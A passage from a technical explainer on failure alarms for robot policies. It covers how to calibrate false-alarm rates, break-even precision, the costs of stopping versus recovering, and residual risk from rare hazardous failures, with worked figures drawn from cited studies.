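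The alarm did better than its guarantees. In the 20% row, it went off on 10.4% of successes on familiar tasks and detected 58.1% of failures by the time they began. At p = 1%, those rates would give a precision of about 5%, or slightly more if later alarms also count. The formula is sound, but Podolinsky and colleagues say that it needs an estimate of the failure rate, which they suggest updating in service with a moving average. The 58% to 71% figures apply only where robots fail about as often as they did in the tests.

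A developer with no recorded failures can still limit the share of alarms that are false if the alarms don't have to be immediate. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that examine a whole batch of new cases at once, using only normal examples for calibration. For robots, the batch could be 1,000 finished rollouts. An engineer might want to pick some of them for review, with successes making up no more than half of the picks on average.

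The engineer measures how unusual each rollout's peak score is by calculating the share of calibration peaks that are at least as high, counting the rollout's own peak as one of them. Flagging every rollout with a share of at most t will flag no more than about 1,000 × t successes by chance. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard statistical method, chooses the largest t for which 1,000 × t is at most half the number of rollouts flagged, so the threshold automatically becomes stricter when few rollouts stand out. If the procedure flags ten rollouts, t can be no higher than 0.5%, and measuring a share that small requires at least 199 calibration successes.

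Bates and colleagues prove that this keeps the expected share of false alarms within the chosen limit. A batch with no alarms counts as having a false share of zero, so a detector that never raises an alarm can also satisfy the guarantee. The engineer has to wait for the batch to finish, so the method suits reviewing recordings but not stopping a robot before it drops something.

### Choosing α for a target precision

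An immediate alarm needs a fixed threshold, and the precision formula can be turned round to find the α it requires. For a target precision T, the false-alarm rate must satisfy

f ≤ p/(1 − p) × d × (1 − T)/T

For half of all alarms to be real, the last factor is 1. With d = 90% and p = 1%, f can be at most 0.91%, so the developer needs to set α no higher than that, well below the usual 5%.

A stricter limit also requires more calibration data, because n + 1 must be at least 1/α. An α of 0.91%, for example, requires at least 109 successes. With too few successes, the implementation of Podolinsky and colleagues sets the threshold to infinity, so the alarm never goes off and the false-alarm rate is zero. The table shows the largest permissible α and the smallest calibration set for other cases, again with d = 90%.

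| Base rate p | Half of alarms real | 80% of alarms real | 90% of alarms real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10%; 9 successes | 2.5%; 39 | 1.1%; 89 |
| 3% | 2.8%; 35 | 0.70%; 143 | 0.31%; 323 |
| 1% | 0.91%; 109 | 0.23%; 439 | 0.10%; 989 |
| 0.1% | 0.090%; 1,109 | 0.023%; 4,439 | 0.010%; 9,989 |

If failures are ten times rarer, calibrating the alarm takes about ten times as many successes. Collecting them may not be hard for a robot in regular work. The humanoid in the logistics test made 150 attempts an hour, and at that speed a robot would collect 1,109 successes in less than eight hours.

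Time-varying thresholds need more data because only the second group of successes, which is used for the ranking, counts towards the minimum. With the 30/70 split that Xu and colleagues used in simulation, a developer needs at least 156 successes in total for half of the alarms to be real at p = 1%, and at least 1,585 at p = 0.1%.

The lowest limit that the ranking method can guarantee depends on the number of successes in the second group. In Xu and colleagues' simulated drinks-can task, that group held 693 successes, enough for a limit as low as 0.14%. In their physical tasks, it held only 12 to 23, and with 23 the lowest limit is 1 in 24, or 4.2%. If f were at that limit on the towel-folding task, where the policy failed in 4% of rollouts, only half of the alarms would be real even if every failure were detected. Xu and colleagues also varied α from 1% to 10%, which made little difference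 on the physical tasks because with so few rollouts several values of α lead to the same threshold.

These minimum sizes assume that d stays at 90% as α falls, which is optimistic because a lower α raises the threshold, and some failures no longer reach it. Podolinsky and colleagues measured this trade-off on familiar tasks with thresholds set by ranking peaks. The middle columns below show their measurements, which count a failure as detected only if the alarm sounded by the time the failure began. The last column applies the same rates to a robot that fails 1% of the time.

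| Target α | Measured f | Failures detected in time | Precision at p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46.1% | 92.1% | 2.0% |
| 20% | 19.2% | 72.9% | 3.7% |
| 10% | 9.3% | 53.4% | 5.5% |

Lowering the target α from 50% to 10% removed four-fifths of the false alarms, but precision less than tripled, and the share of failures missed rose from 8% to 47%. The data don't show what would happen at α = 0.91%. If the detection rate fell to 50%, α would have to be 0.51%, and the higher threshold this requires could reduce detection further.

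A developer therefore can't choose α from a table alone. The developer can set a threshold, measure d at that threshold on labelled failures, recalculate the precision and adjust α if necessary. These adjustments can overfit the threshold to those failures, so the final measurement of d should use failures that weren't used to choose the threshold.

### How much f varies between calibration sets

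α limits only the average of f over possible calibration sets, so the f that one developer gets can be well above or below α. Using an earlier result, Bates and colleagues show that if the scores have no ties and the successes are independent, f follows a Beta distribution with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ, where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down.

The threshold is the ℓ-th highest calibration peak, and f is the chance that a new success exceeds it. The threshold is higher, and f lower, when the calibration set happens to contain unusually high peaks than when it contains none.

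For n = 50 and α = 5%, (n + 1)α is 2.55, so ℓ is 2 and the threshold is the second-highest peak. The average false-alarm rate is 3.9%, slightly below the developer's 5% target. But the middle 90% of the distribution of f runs from about 0.7% to 9.1%, and f exceeds 5% in 28% of cases. On a robot that fails 1% of the time, with d = 90%, the precision would be 56% if f were 0.7% and 9% if f were 9.1%. The actual difference in precision is probably smaller, because a threshold low enough to cause many false alarms also detects more failures.

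The smallest calibration sets in the earlier table have the same problem more severely, because their threshold is the single highest peak. With 109 successes and a target of 0.91%, the middle 90% of the distribution for f runs from 0.05% to 2.7%. Across that range, precision at p = 1% and d = 90% falls from 95% to 25%. The 50% precision target is therefore possible on average with 109 successes, but a particular developer has little assurance of reaching it.

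Bates and colleagues show that the relative spread of f shrinks roughly as 1/√(nα), where nα is about the number of calibration successes above the threshold. The total number of successes can therefore be misleading. With 1,600 successes, a threshold meant for a 1% limit still gives an f above 1.5% about 3% of the time. For f to vary by only about a fifth of its average, ℓ has to be around 25, which takes about 2,750 successes at α = 0.91%.

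A developer who mainly wants to keep f within the limit α needs fewer successes. With the threshold at the highest peak, the chance that f exceeds α is (1 − α)ⁿ. Reducing this chance to 5% takes 329 successes for α = 0.91% and 3,324 for α = 0.09%, about three times the minimum in each case. However, the threshold will usually be stricter than necessary and so miss more failures. Bates and colleagues likewise found that guarantees for a single calibration set can reduce detection power.

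Two monitors that Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tuned to a 5% false-alarm rate reached 7.25% and 7.04% on new episodes. At p = 1% and d = 90%, an increase in f from 5% to 7.25% would lower the precision from 15% to 11%.

### When conditions change

More calibration data narrows the random spread of f, but it doesn't help if successful rollouts in service look different from those used for calibration. For example, when Xu and colleagues tested alarms with crumpled and green towels, some flagged nearly every success.

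The policy failed on 42% of rollouts with the crumpled towel, so an alarm that always went off would have a precision of 42%. That is higher than the 15% of the alarm in the opening example, even though the odds of failure are 18 times higher when that alarm goes off. An alarm's precision therefore needs to be compared with the failure rate in the same test.

Thresholds calibrated in the changed conditions worked better, but there was little data for calibrating them. For the crumpled towel, Xu and colleagues had 17 successes and used 4 of them to find the average. Even a threshold set at the largest excess among the other 13 would give an average false-alarm rate of 1 in 14, or about 7%, above the nominal 5%.

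Podolinsky and colleagues found that both the false-alarm rate, f, and detection got worse on unfamiliar tasks. With a 10% target, f rose from 9.3% to 15.6%, and the share of failures detected in time fell from 53.4% to 35.3%. For a robot that fails 1% of the time, these changes would lower the precision from 5.5% to 2.2%. With a 50% target, f reached 79.2% on unfamiliar tasks.

Podolinsky and colleagues report in their abstract that, for the methods they compared with VLA-TuG, the limits held on unfamiliar tasks in at most 21% of runs. In their full table, however, ranking peaks kept f within its limit in half of the runs at the 10% target and in none at targets of 30% and above. Because the runs had some unfamiliar tasks in common, they treat these shares as trends rather than precise rates.

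A change in conditions usually affects the failure rate as well, which can push precision the other way. When the camera moved in the drinks-can task, the failure rate p rose from 2% to 16%. If an alarm kept its 90% detection rate and 5% false-alarm rate through that change, its precision would rise from 27% to 77% only because the robot failed more often. For precision to stay at 27%, the ratio d/f would have to fall from 18 to about 2. An operator who sees precision rise should therefore check the failure rate before concluding that the alarm has improved.

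Tests can also hide a rise in f if they vary the failures but not the successes. Axelsson suspected this had happened in a large evaluation of intrusion detectors for the US defence research agency DARPA. When the testers introduced new kinds of attack, detection rates fell sharply but false-alarm rates did not rise. He attributed this to the harmless network traffic staying the same between training and testing. A robot developer could make the same mistake by staging new kinds of failure but reusing ordinary successes from the laboratory.

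## Deciding whether an alarm is worth acting on

An alarm can be worth acting on even if most of its warnings are false. Suppose a person walks over to a robot each time its alarm goes off, a needless trip wastes one minute, and catching a real failure saves twenty minutes of cleaning up. If only one alarm in ten is real, the person wastes nine minutes on needless trips for every twenty minutes saved. If catching a real failure saved only ten seconds, the trips would waste more time than they saved.

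### Break-even precision

Let B be what acting on a real alarm saves and C what acting on a false one costs, each compared with ignoring the same alarm. If a share q of alarms are real, acting on an alarm gains qB − (1 − q)C on average. This is positive when

q > C/(B + C)

The right-hand side is the break-even precision. If a real alarm saves twenty minutes and a false one wastes one minute, it is 1/21, or 4.8%. If a real alarm saves only ten seconds, it rises to 60/70, or 86%. An alarm with a precision of 15%, like the one in the previous section's opening example, is worth acting on in the first case but not in the second.

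Only the ratio of B to C matters. With the break-even precision as the target T, the previous section's limit on the false-alarm rate becomes

f < p/(1 − p) × d × B/C

If a robot fails 1% of the time and an alarm detects 90% of failures, the limit on α is 18% when B is twenty times C and 0.15% when B is a sixth of C. The usual choice of α = 5% does not depend on B or C.

The rule is standard in decision theory. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives it for programs that sort cases into two classes. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives the threshold as C_FP/(C_FP + C_FN), the cost of a false positive divided by the combined cost of a false positive and a false negative. *The threshold model revisited* explains how doctors use the same reasoning to decide how probable a disease must be before they treat it.

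The rule also works in reverse, which helps when nobody can put a number on the harm of each error. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A robot's operator could likewise say how many needless stops they would accept to catch one real failure.

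Elkan warns against measuring costs from different baselines. In the cost table supplied with a well-known German loan dataset, refusing a good customer costs the bank 1 and refusing a bad one costs nothing, although the bank's cash flow is the same either way. Counting a reset against false alarms but not against true ones would be the same mistake with a robot. The reset can be left out of B only if the failure would have required one anyway. Similarly, B should include the price of a broken glass only if stopping the robot would have saved the glass.

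Precision is an average over all of an alarm's warnings, so it can be high enough overall even when the weakest warnings aren't worth acting on. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026), which pairs an alarm with a recovery routine, reports results at two thresholds for 2,772 rollouts, of which 135 failed. The stricter threshold flagged 80% of failures and 2.0% of successes, which works out to a precision of about 67%. The looser one flagged 96% and 6.1%, which works out to about 45%. The extra alarms at the looser threshold fell on about 22 failures and 108 successes, so only 17% of them were correct. If acting on alarms were worthwhile only above 40% precision, the looser threshold would still be better than no alarm, but the stricter one would be better still.

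### A test of stopping and restarting

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated these costs for simulated robot arms with a method they call RESCUE. They ran two policies, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, for a total of 1,562 episodes. The main results come from 962 of these, 481 per policy, in which the scenes or instructions differed from the standard tasks. The rest used the standard tasks, and in some of them the researchers added noise to OpenVLA-OFT's movements to weaken it.

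When an alarm goes off, the robot abandons the attempt, someone resets the scene, and a new attempt begins. Without an alarm, a failing attempt runs until the time limit of 220 steps and then needs a reset too. To compare time with resets, the researchers count the time of a median successful attempt as 0.1 resets.

Their formula for the break-even false-alarm rate is

f* = p/(1 − p) × d × c_t(T_f − t_d) / (Δ + C_never), where Δ = 1 + c_t(t_fa − T_s)

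This is the limit on f given earlier, with B = c_t(T_f − t_d) and C = Δ + C_never. The table defines the symbols and gives their values for a simple alarm that measures how long the robot's hand has been nearly still. The last four rows are calculated from the paper's inputs.

| Quantity | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| p: share of attempts that fail | 13.7% | 11.4% |
| d: share of failures that trigger an alarm | 87.9% | 51.9% |
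| c_t: cost of one step, in resets | 0.00103 | 0.00089 |
| T_f: length of a failed attempt, in steps | 220 | 220 |
| t_d: average step of an alarm on a failure | 133.0 | 129.3 |
| t_fa: average step of a false alarm | 61.9 | 62.7 |
| T_s: average full length of the successes that the alarm interrupts | 116.0 | 128.9 |
| C_never: cost per completed task with no alarm, in resets | 0.297 | 0.255 |
| f*: break-even false-alarm rate | 1.01% | 0.45% |
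| f: realised false-alarm rate | 7.25% | 7.04% |
| B: saving from a real alarm, in resets | 0.090 | 0.081 |
| C: cost of a false alarm, in resets | 1.24 | 1.20 |
| Break-even precision, C/(B + C) | 93% | 94% |
| Actual precision | 66% | 49% |

With OpenVLA-OFT, a real alarm comes at step 133 on average and saves the 87 steps left before the timeout, equivalent to 0.09 resets. It doesn't save the reset itself, because the failed attempt would have needed one anyway. A false alarm comes at about step 62 of an attempt that would have succeeded at step 116. It saves 54 steps, equivalent to 0.06 resets, but requires a full reset, and the robot must then complete the task from scratch, which takes the equivalent of another 0.30 resets on average. The net loss is 1.24 resets, about 14 times the saving from a real alarm.

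In 1,000 attempts, the alarm goes off on about 121 of the 137 failures, which saves 10.8 resets. It also interrupts about 63 of the 863 successes, which adds 77.7 resets. The net loss is 66.8 resets, or 0.0835 for each of the 800 attempts that still succeed. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues got the same figure by adding up the resets from each episode directly, with a 95% interval of 0.029 to 0.139. Using the alarm takes about 28% more resets per completed task than never intervening.

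Even a detector that caught every failure at the first step could not raise many more false alarms and still be worth acting on. It would save all 220 steps, or 0.23 resets, per failure. Its false-alarm rate could then be at most 2.8% to 3.3% with OpenVLA-OFT and 2.0% to 2.4% with π0.5, depending on when the false alarms came. A false-alarm rate of exactly 5%, the common target, would exceed all of these limits.

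These policies failed on more than one attempt in ten. If OpenVLA-OFT failed on only 1% and the other inputs stayed the same, even the perfect detector would be worth acting on only if its false-alarm rate were below about 0.2%. The real alarm's break-even precision would barely change, at 92%, because it depends mainly on the time lost to a reset and the time saved. But at the same detection and false-alarm rates, its actual precision would fall from 66% to 11%.

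### Good detection scores and poor value

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested whether a developer could have foreseen these losses from the usual scores. They judged the real alarms on several test sets by five detection and timing measures, including three versions of AUROC, and 61 of the 75 verdicts favoured the alarm. For the same 15 combinations of alarm and test set, they also compared the losses from using the alarm with those from never intervening. The alarm did not clearly reduce losses in any of them. The test sets overlap and the measures are related, so the results counted here are not independent.

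An alarm can pass the cost test, since a decoy that used the true outcomes passed it on all four test sets. Comparing an alarm with random alarms at the same rate is a much easier test to pass. Five of the 15 combinations passed this comparison, but a deliberately reversed version of the hand-movement alarm also passed it on all four sets.

None of the alarms was worth acting on, for different reasons. The hand-movement alarm went off late. The SAFE-style alarm had a false-alarm rate of 26.5% against a 5% target, which added the equivalent of 0.50 resets per completed task. An alarm for π0.5 that measured disagreement between several planned movements had a false-alarm rate of 2.3%. At that rate, an alarm that caught every failure would at least break even, but this one still had an estimated loss equivalent to 0.02 resets per task.

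With OpenVLA-OFT, stopping every attempt at step 168 did better than the hand-movement alarm. Half of the successes had finished by step 97, so this late stop interrupted few of them. The estimated loss was 0.004 resets per completed task, and the interval included zero. A developer should therefore compare an alarm against both a shorter time limit and doing nothing.

The researchers also chose thresholds to minimise cost instead of aiming for 5% false alarms. In five of eight combinations of alarm and response, the resulting threshold never triggered an alarm on new episodes. Only one combination had an estimated saving, 0.006 resets per task, with an interval that included zero.

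### When the alarm comes

Under stop-and-reset, a later alarm saves less time. In the OpenVLA-OFT example, a real alarm at step 200 would save only 0.02 resets, which would raise the break-even precision to about 98%. Timing matters even more if the robot tries to rescue the attempt, because a late alarm may come when the attempt can no longer succeed.

To measure how long that chance lasts, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues saved the full state of the simulator and policy every eight or ten steps. They restarted from these saved points a total of 128,340 times, either letting the policy continue or running a short recovery routine first. They called a point recoverable if a cautious estimate of the success rate from there, within the time remaining, was at least 50%.

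When the policy simply continued, only 14 of OpenVLA-OFT's 66 failures had any recoverable point, and the median last recoverable point was step 44. The hand-movement alarm went off at step 133 on average in failures. Each of the real alarms came after the last recoverable point in more than half of the comparable cases. But random alarms were also too late in about 73% of OpenVLA-OFT's recoverable failures, so lateness alone doesn't show that an alarm is worse than chance.

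A detection rate for such a robot should count only alarms that arrive in time. *PREFAIL* provides a dataset of lifting and placing tasks that marks the last moment when someone can still prevent each failure. *CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also allows for the time the robot needs to work out new movements, and counts a detection as timely only if the correction can start while recovery is still possible.

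### What the robot does after the alarm

The recovery routine tested by Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues takes 20 or 30 steps to pause the arm, lower and open the gripper if it was closing, lift the arm and hand control back to the policy. With this routine, 33 of OpenVLA-OFT's 66 failures had a recoverable point, compared with 14 when the policy continued without it. For π0.5, the number was 25 of 55 with or without the routine. For the weakened versions of OpenVLA-OFT, it fell with the routine from 50 to 43 of 51 failures and from 51 to 41 of 87.

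Using the routine instead of a reset cut the extra loss from the alarms by a factor of 3.1 to 13.4. The routine's 20 or 30 steps add a loss of only 0.02 to 0.03 resets, so a false alarm does little harm unless the routine spoils the attempt. Even so, no alarm clearly gave a lower loss than never intervening in the two main tests.

On the weakened policies, which failed more often, the SAFE-style alarm led to fewer resets per completed task than never intervening in three of six tests, even with a full reset after each alarm. The largest reduction was 0.043 resets per completed task, with a policy that failed 34% of the time. However, a high failure rate did not guarantee a reduction. On the policy with the most noise, which failed on 87 of 150 attempts, the hand-movement alarm added 0.26 resets per task.

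Liu and colleagues found a clearer benefit from a response that doesn't stop the robot. Their policy plans a block of movements at a time and normally carries it out without using new images. CheckVLA predicts the camera images as the robot moves and raises an alarm when the real ones differ too much. The same policy then revises the rest of the block while the robot keeps moving. They calibrated the alarm's threshold on successes.

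In simulated household tasks, CheckVLA raised the success rate from 61.4% to 68.9% but did harm in 2.7% of cases. If that 2.7% is a share of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, CheckVLA rescued about 24% of those that would have failed. At these rates, it rescues more attempts than it spoils only if the robot would otherwise fail on more than about 10% of them. On a robot that fails 1% of the time, success would fall by about 2.4 percentage points, unless the alarm interfered less often there.

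The method of correction also mattered. In tests with staged disturbances, Liu and colleagues compared several ways of rewriting the robot's movements after identical alarms. The best rescued 16.9% of cases and harmed 2.8%. Generating new movements without matching them to those already under way rescued 10.1% and harmed 8.9%.

*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) directly compares two responses to the same alarm in software agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks in many steps. The agents were monitored as they fixed faults in real software projects. With one model and a 25% false-alarm target, 58.8% of alarms were real. After each alarm, the agent restarted either from scratch or with the option of reusing its earlier code edits. The break-even precisions in the table are calculated from the measured gains and losses.

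| Response | Detected failures that became successes | Interrupted successes that were lost | Break-even precision | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start from nothing | 20.2% | 27.5% | 58% | +0.2 points |
| Offer the earlier edits | 28.9% | 8.8% | 23% | +5.2 points |

The same alarm therefore barely broke even with one response but was clearly useful with the other. The better response also increased computing more, by a net 43.8% compared with 18.2%, and these break-even figures don't include that increase.

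Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) apply the same algebra to a whole system in *The Intervention Paradox*. If an intervention rescues a share r of failures and spoils a share h of successes, it raises the success rate only when the failure rate p is greater than h/(r + h). Their alarm for software agents had an AUROC of 0.94, yet acting on it cut one agent's success rate on a question-answering test from 64% to 38%. They suggest measuring r and h by running 50 to 100 tasks with and without the intervention. For a robot that rarely fails, a pilot of that size would include too few failures to estimate r.

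Two alarms can also indicate the same chance of failure but call for different responses. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, replayed agents' attempts at simulated household tasks from the same point, trying a different response each time. When the failure score was above 0.7, handing over to a more capable helper was the best choice in 46% of cases, and giving up was best in 48%. Recalibrating the score can't separate these cases, because it leaves their order unchanged. With a controller trained on the results of intervening, agents on new tasks handed over to a stronger model in 35% of episodes instead of 48%, and the success rate rose from 37% to 45%.

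### How far the robot result reaches

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues chose the penalty for a reset instead of measuring it. They also tried penalties equal to between two and twenty median successful attempts, and the hand-movement alarm lost between 0.055 and 0.087 resets per completed OpenVLA-OFT task. Extending the same calculation shows that this alarm would break even only if the penalty were about 0.8 of a successful attempt.

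Some real robots can reset themselves that quickly. Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, built a small arm that moves a cube onto a tray and back. In its first unattended session, successful attempts took 18 to 40 seconds, with a limit of about 48 seconds per attempt. A reset ten times as long as a success would take three to seven minutes, which is plausible if a person has to come over. But if the cube is still within reach, the arm needs only about five seconds to return to its starting position before trying again. On such a robot, stopping a failing attempt early could be worthwhile, provided the stop doesn't leave the cube out of reach.

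The cost model also assumes that a new attempt is as likely to succeed as any other. The small arm's results are consistent with this. After a failed attempt to put the cube on the tray, the next attempt succeeded 8 times out of 13, close to the overall rate of 28 out of 47. A robot that keeps failing on one awkward object would gain less from starting again and would need more attempts for each completed task.

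All the robot evidence from Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues comes from simulation, and their altered scenes are variants of only ten basic tasks. The interval for the alarm's loss widens to between 0.023 and 0.279 resets after allowing for similarities between variants of the same task, but it stays above zero.

The main limitation is that every failure in the study was a timeout. The analysis counts time and resets but no damage or injury, so a correct alarm can save only the remaining steps of an attempt that would fail anyway. If a correct alarm saved an average of 0.64 resets instead of 0.09, the OpenVLA-OFT alarm would break even at the same 66% precision. Preventing damage equivalent to the time of five or six successful attempts would be enough, as long as the alarm came before the damage.

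## Separating rare hazardous failures from frequent benign ones

The stop-and-reset calculation measured each failure by the time it wasted. Some failures also damage things or hurt people, but these are usually much rarer than failures that only waste time. A detection rate averaged over all failures therefore mostly reflects the harmless ones. To find out whether an alarm protects anyone, a developer has to sort failures by consequence and count detections separately for each class.

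### Sorting failures by consequence

*Stow* reports totals for 100,000 attempts by an Amazon robot to pack items into fabric bins in a working warehouse. Human observers checked the outcomes, which show how much the counts of hazardous and benign failures can differ.

| Outcome | Attempts | Share of failures | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item not packed but still in the gripper | 9,311 | 65.8% | The robot loses one cycle, about 18 to 20 seconds, and can try again later |
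| Item dropped on the floor | 3,767 | 26.6% | A person has to deal with it |
| Other defects, such as an item hanging out of a bin | 819 | 5.8% | May cause trouble when the bins move |
| Item damaged | 244 | 1.7% | A person has to deal with it, and the item may be lost |

The robot failed in 14.1% of attempts but damaged an item in only 0.24%. An alarm that detected every failure except damage would therefore have a detection rate of 98.3%. But damage can make the system commercially unviable, whereas the researchers expect even a mature version to waste about 3% of its cycles. More than a quarter of the damage came from items hitting the floor, so preventing drops would also prevent some damage.

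Amazon's tote-picking robots can leave an item in the tote, drop it, damage it, or pick up two items at once. Double picks cause errors further down the line, and someone has to remove and replace damaged items. Reducing one type of failure may not reduce another. *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* reports a trial with projected reductions of about 40% in mispicks and items outside the work area, but only 2% in double picks.

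Whether a failure is hazardous or benign depends on more than the robot's mistake. Podolinsky and colleagues label failures with ten modes, one of which covers knocking over, pushing away or dropping an object. These mistakes are benign with a sponge but hazardous with a pan of hot oil. The mode can still help an operator choose a response. Their alarm estimates the most likely modes, and they suggest responding to the riskiest of the top three with a stop, a retry or a handover to a person.

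Each class then needs three numbers of its own. For class k, let pₖ be the share of rollouts that end in it, dₖ the share of those that trigger an alarm, and Lₖ the loss from missing such a failure instead of catching it. If p is the total failure rate and a false stop costs C, the alarm's errors cost on average, per rollout,

p₁(1 − d₁)L₁ + p₂(1 − d₂)L₂ + … + (1 − p)fC

Calibrating on successes limits only the last term, through f.

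### A worked example

Suppose a robot makes 100,000 attempts with an alarm that goes off on 5% of successes. The robot fails 2,000 times in ways that only waste time and ten times in ways that could injure someone. The detection counts and prices in the table are invented.

| Outcome | Rollouts | Alarm | No alarm | Price of an error | Total cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign failure | 2,000 | 1,800 | 200 | 2 per miss | 400 |
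| Hazardous failure | 10 | 2 | 8 | 10,000 per miss | 80,000 |
| Success | 97,990 | 4,900 | 93,090 | 1 per false stop | 4,900 |

The pooled detection rate is 1,802 of 2,010, or 89.7%, although the alarm misses eight of the ten hazardous failures. The rate would be 89.6% if the alarm missed all ten and 90.0% if it caught them all, a difference too small to show how well the alarm detects hazardous failures.

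A developer who has measured only f doesn't know how many failures of either kind the alarm misses. Missed benign failures could cause up to 4,000 units of loss, and missed hazardous ones up to 100,000, even though hazards make up only 0.5% of failures. Measuring benign detection more precisely would therefore barely reduce the uncertainty in the total loss.

Ordinary operation also reduces uncertainty about the detection rate for hazardous failures slowly. If 100,000 rollouts produce ten hazardous failures and the alarm detects two, the 95% interval for that rate runs from 2.5% to 56%. The frequency of hazardous failures is uncertain too, since a count of ten is compatible with a long-run average of about 5 to 18 per 100,000 rollouts.

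Even so, the alarm is worth having. False stops cost 4,900 units and catching benign failures saves 3,600, so the alarm must save another 1,300 by catching hazardous failures to break even. Catching 1.3% of them would be enough. The alarm catches 20%, for a net saving of 18,700 units. Break-even precision is a way to check whether an alarm saves more than it costs.

Whether the alarm is worth using and whether the robot is safe enough are separate questions. The alarm still misses eight hazards, which account for 94% of the remaining loss. If each missed hazard caused a loss of 100,000 units instead of 10,000, the alarm would have to catch only 0.13% of hazards to break even, but the loss from the eight misses would rise to 800,000 units.

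Amazon's stowing robot presents a similar choice with a real warning sign. Elastic bands hold items in the bins, and in 4.8% of attempts the robot doesn't move the bands fully out of the way. It carries on even when it detects this, because 60% of such attempts still succeed. Attempts with this problem cause 19% of all drops. If the robot detected every such case and gave up, it would avoid about 720 drops in 100,000 attempts but abandon about 2,880 attempts that would have succeeded. Giving up is worthwhile if one drop is worse than losing about four successful attempts. The researchers say the robot's behaviour needs to change as they deploy it more widely, and they are developing a model to decide when to abort.

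### Pooled scores in real tests

Measured detection rates do differ this much between classes. In *ARMBench*, Mitash, Wang and colleagues (2023) published images and videos from an Amazon picking arm, with labels for two kinds of defect. A package defect means that the packaging opens or the item comes apart, and a double pick means that the arm lifts more than one item. They trained an image classifier on examples of both. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it detected 73% of package defects, 34% of double picks and 57% of defects overall.

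The 57% depends on the dataset's mix of about three package defects for every two double picks. If nine in ten defects were double picks, the same classifier would detect 38% of all defects. A second classifier, which used video, detected 69% of opened packages with a 23% false-alarm rate, and 79% of items that came apart with a 3% false-alarm rate. Mitash and colleagues say that a missed defect costs more than a false alarm, and that warehouses typically need more than 95% detection with less than 1% false alarms.

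Overall accuracy can hide poor performance on a dangerous class even more thoroughly. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues, 2026) tested how well three general-purpose models that read images and text could label moments in robot navigation as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. A moment was unsafe if the robot made contact with a person or obstacle, or was within roughly half a metre of one. Only 4.1% of the 34,912 camera frames were unsafe.

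One of the most accurate configurations labelled 73.2% of frames correctly but detected none of the unsafe ones. Labelling every frame safe would have been 71.6% accurate. Adding data on the robot's motion and distance to obstacles lowered that configuration's accuracy to 72.8% but raised the share of potentially unsafe frames it detected from 31% to 50%. Across 96 configurations, no model detected more than 1.06% of the unsafe frames.

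These are per-frame rates, not miss rates for an alarm. Farooq and colleagues treat the label "potentially unsafe" as a warning, so a model could warn of a collision in time without ever using the label "unsafe". The figures still show that a model can have respectable accuracy while being almost unable to recognise the most dangerous class.

A monitor's measured performance also depends on what is counted. Guerin, Sena Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, simulated a car that brakes when a neural network detects a pedestrian ahead. A monitor stopped the car if the images looked faulty or the detections were inconsistent. Over 53 runs, most with disturbed images, the monitor flagged about three-quarters of the frames in which the network made an error. Without the monitor, about eight runs would have ended in a collision, and it prevented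 only half of these collisions. It also cut the time the car spent driving by 80%, although its false alarms looked modest when counted frame by frame.

With only eight collisions, the true share prevented could be anywhere from about 16% to 84%. But the comparison shows why a developer should count prevented harm directly, because a monitor can flag many errors that would never cause a collision and miss one that does.

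### Calculating the residual risk

Residual risk is the harm that remains with the alarm in use. For one class of hazard it is

residual risk = h × m × S × (1 − g)

where h is how often the hazard occurs per rollout, m is the alarm's miss rate for it, S is the severity, and g is the share of missed hazards that other protections catch. In the worked example, the residual risk without other protections is 0.0001 × 0.8 × 10,000, or 0.8 units per rollout. A second protection that caught nine-tenths of the missed hazards would reduce it to 0.08.

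The developer has to estimate g from hazards that the alarm missed. Two protections that use the same camera may both miss a hazard that the camera doesn't capture. If the second catches 90% of all hazards but only 20% of those the alarm misses, the residual risk is 0.64, eight times what it would be if the two worked independently.

Adding monitors can also make a system much less useful. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) tested a vision system for aircraft landing that made errors on about 20% of images. With all three kinds of monitor running, the system correctly rejected about half of the sources of error. It also lost roughly 30% of its useful output (an availability cost of about 0.3).

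If nobody has a bound on the miss rate, the calculation should use m = 1, which assumes that the alarm misses every hazardous failure. The case for safety then has to rest on how rare the hazard is, how severe it is and what other safeguards catch it. Guerin and colleagues define a monitor's safety gain as the hazard it removes and its residual hazard as what is left, so the two add up to the hazard of the system without the monitor. If the gain is unknown, the only safe assumption is that all of the original hazard remains.

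Assuming a miss rate of 1 barely changes the result for an alarm that caught two hazards out of ten, because the 95% interval for its miss rate reaches 97.5%. Showing with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 10% would require the alarm to catch 29 hazards in a row. At ten hazards per 100,000 rollouts, that takes about 290,000 rollouts, during which people have to let the robot get into dangerous situations. A way around this, using simulated failures and statistical certification of miss rates, is discussed in a later section.

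### The comparison with functional safety

Functional safety engineers have long done this calculation for the systems that shut down chemical plants and industrial machines in an emergency. They call each time the system must act a "demand". The frequency of accidents is the demand rate multiplied by the probability of failure on demand. Both terms have counterparts in a robot alarm.

| Functional safety | Robot alarm |
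|---|---|
| Demand rate | How often hazardous failures occur |
| Probability of failure on demand | Miss rate for hazardous failures |
| Spurious trip: a shutdown with no danger present | False alarm |
| Dangerous undetected failure: a hidden fault that stops the protection from working | A score that doesn't rise for some kind of hazard, unknown to anyone |

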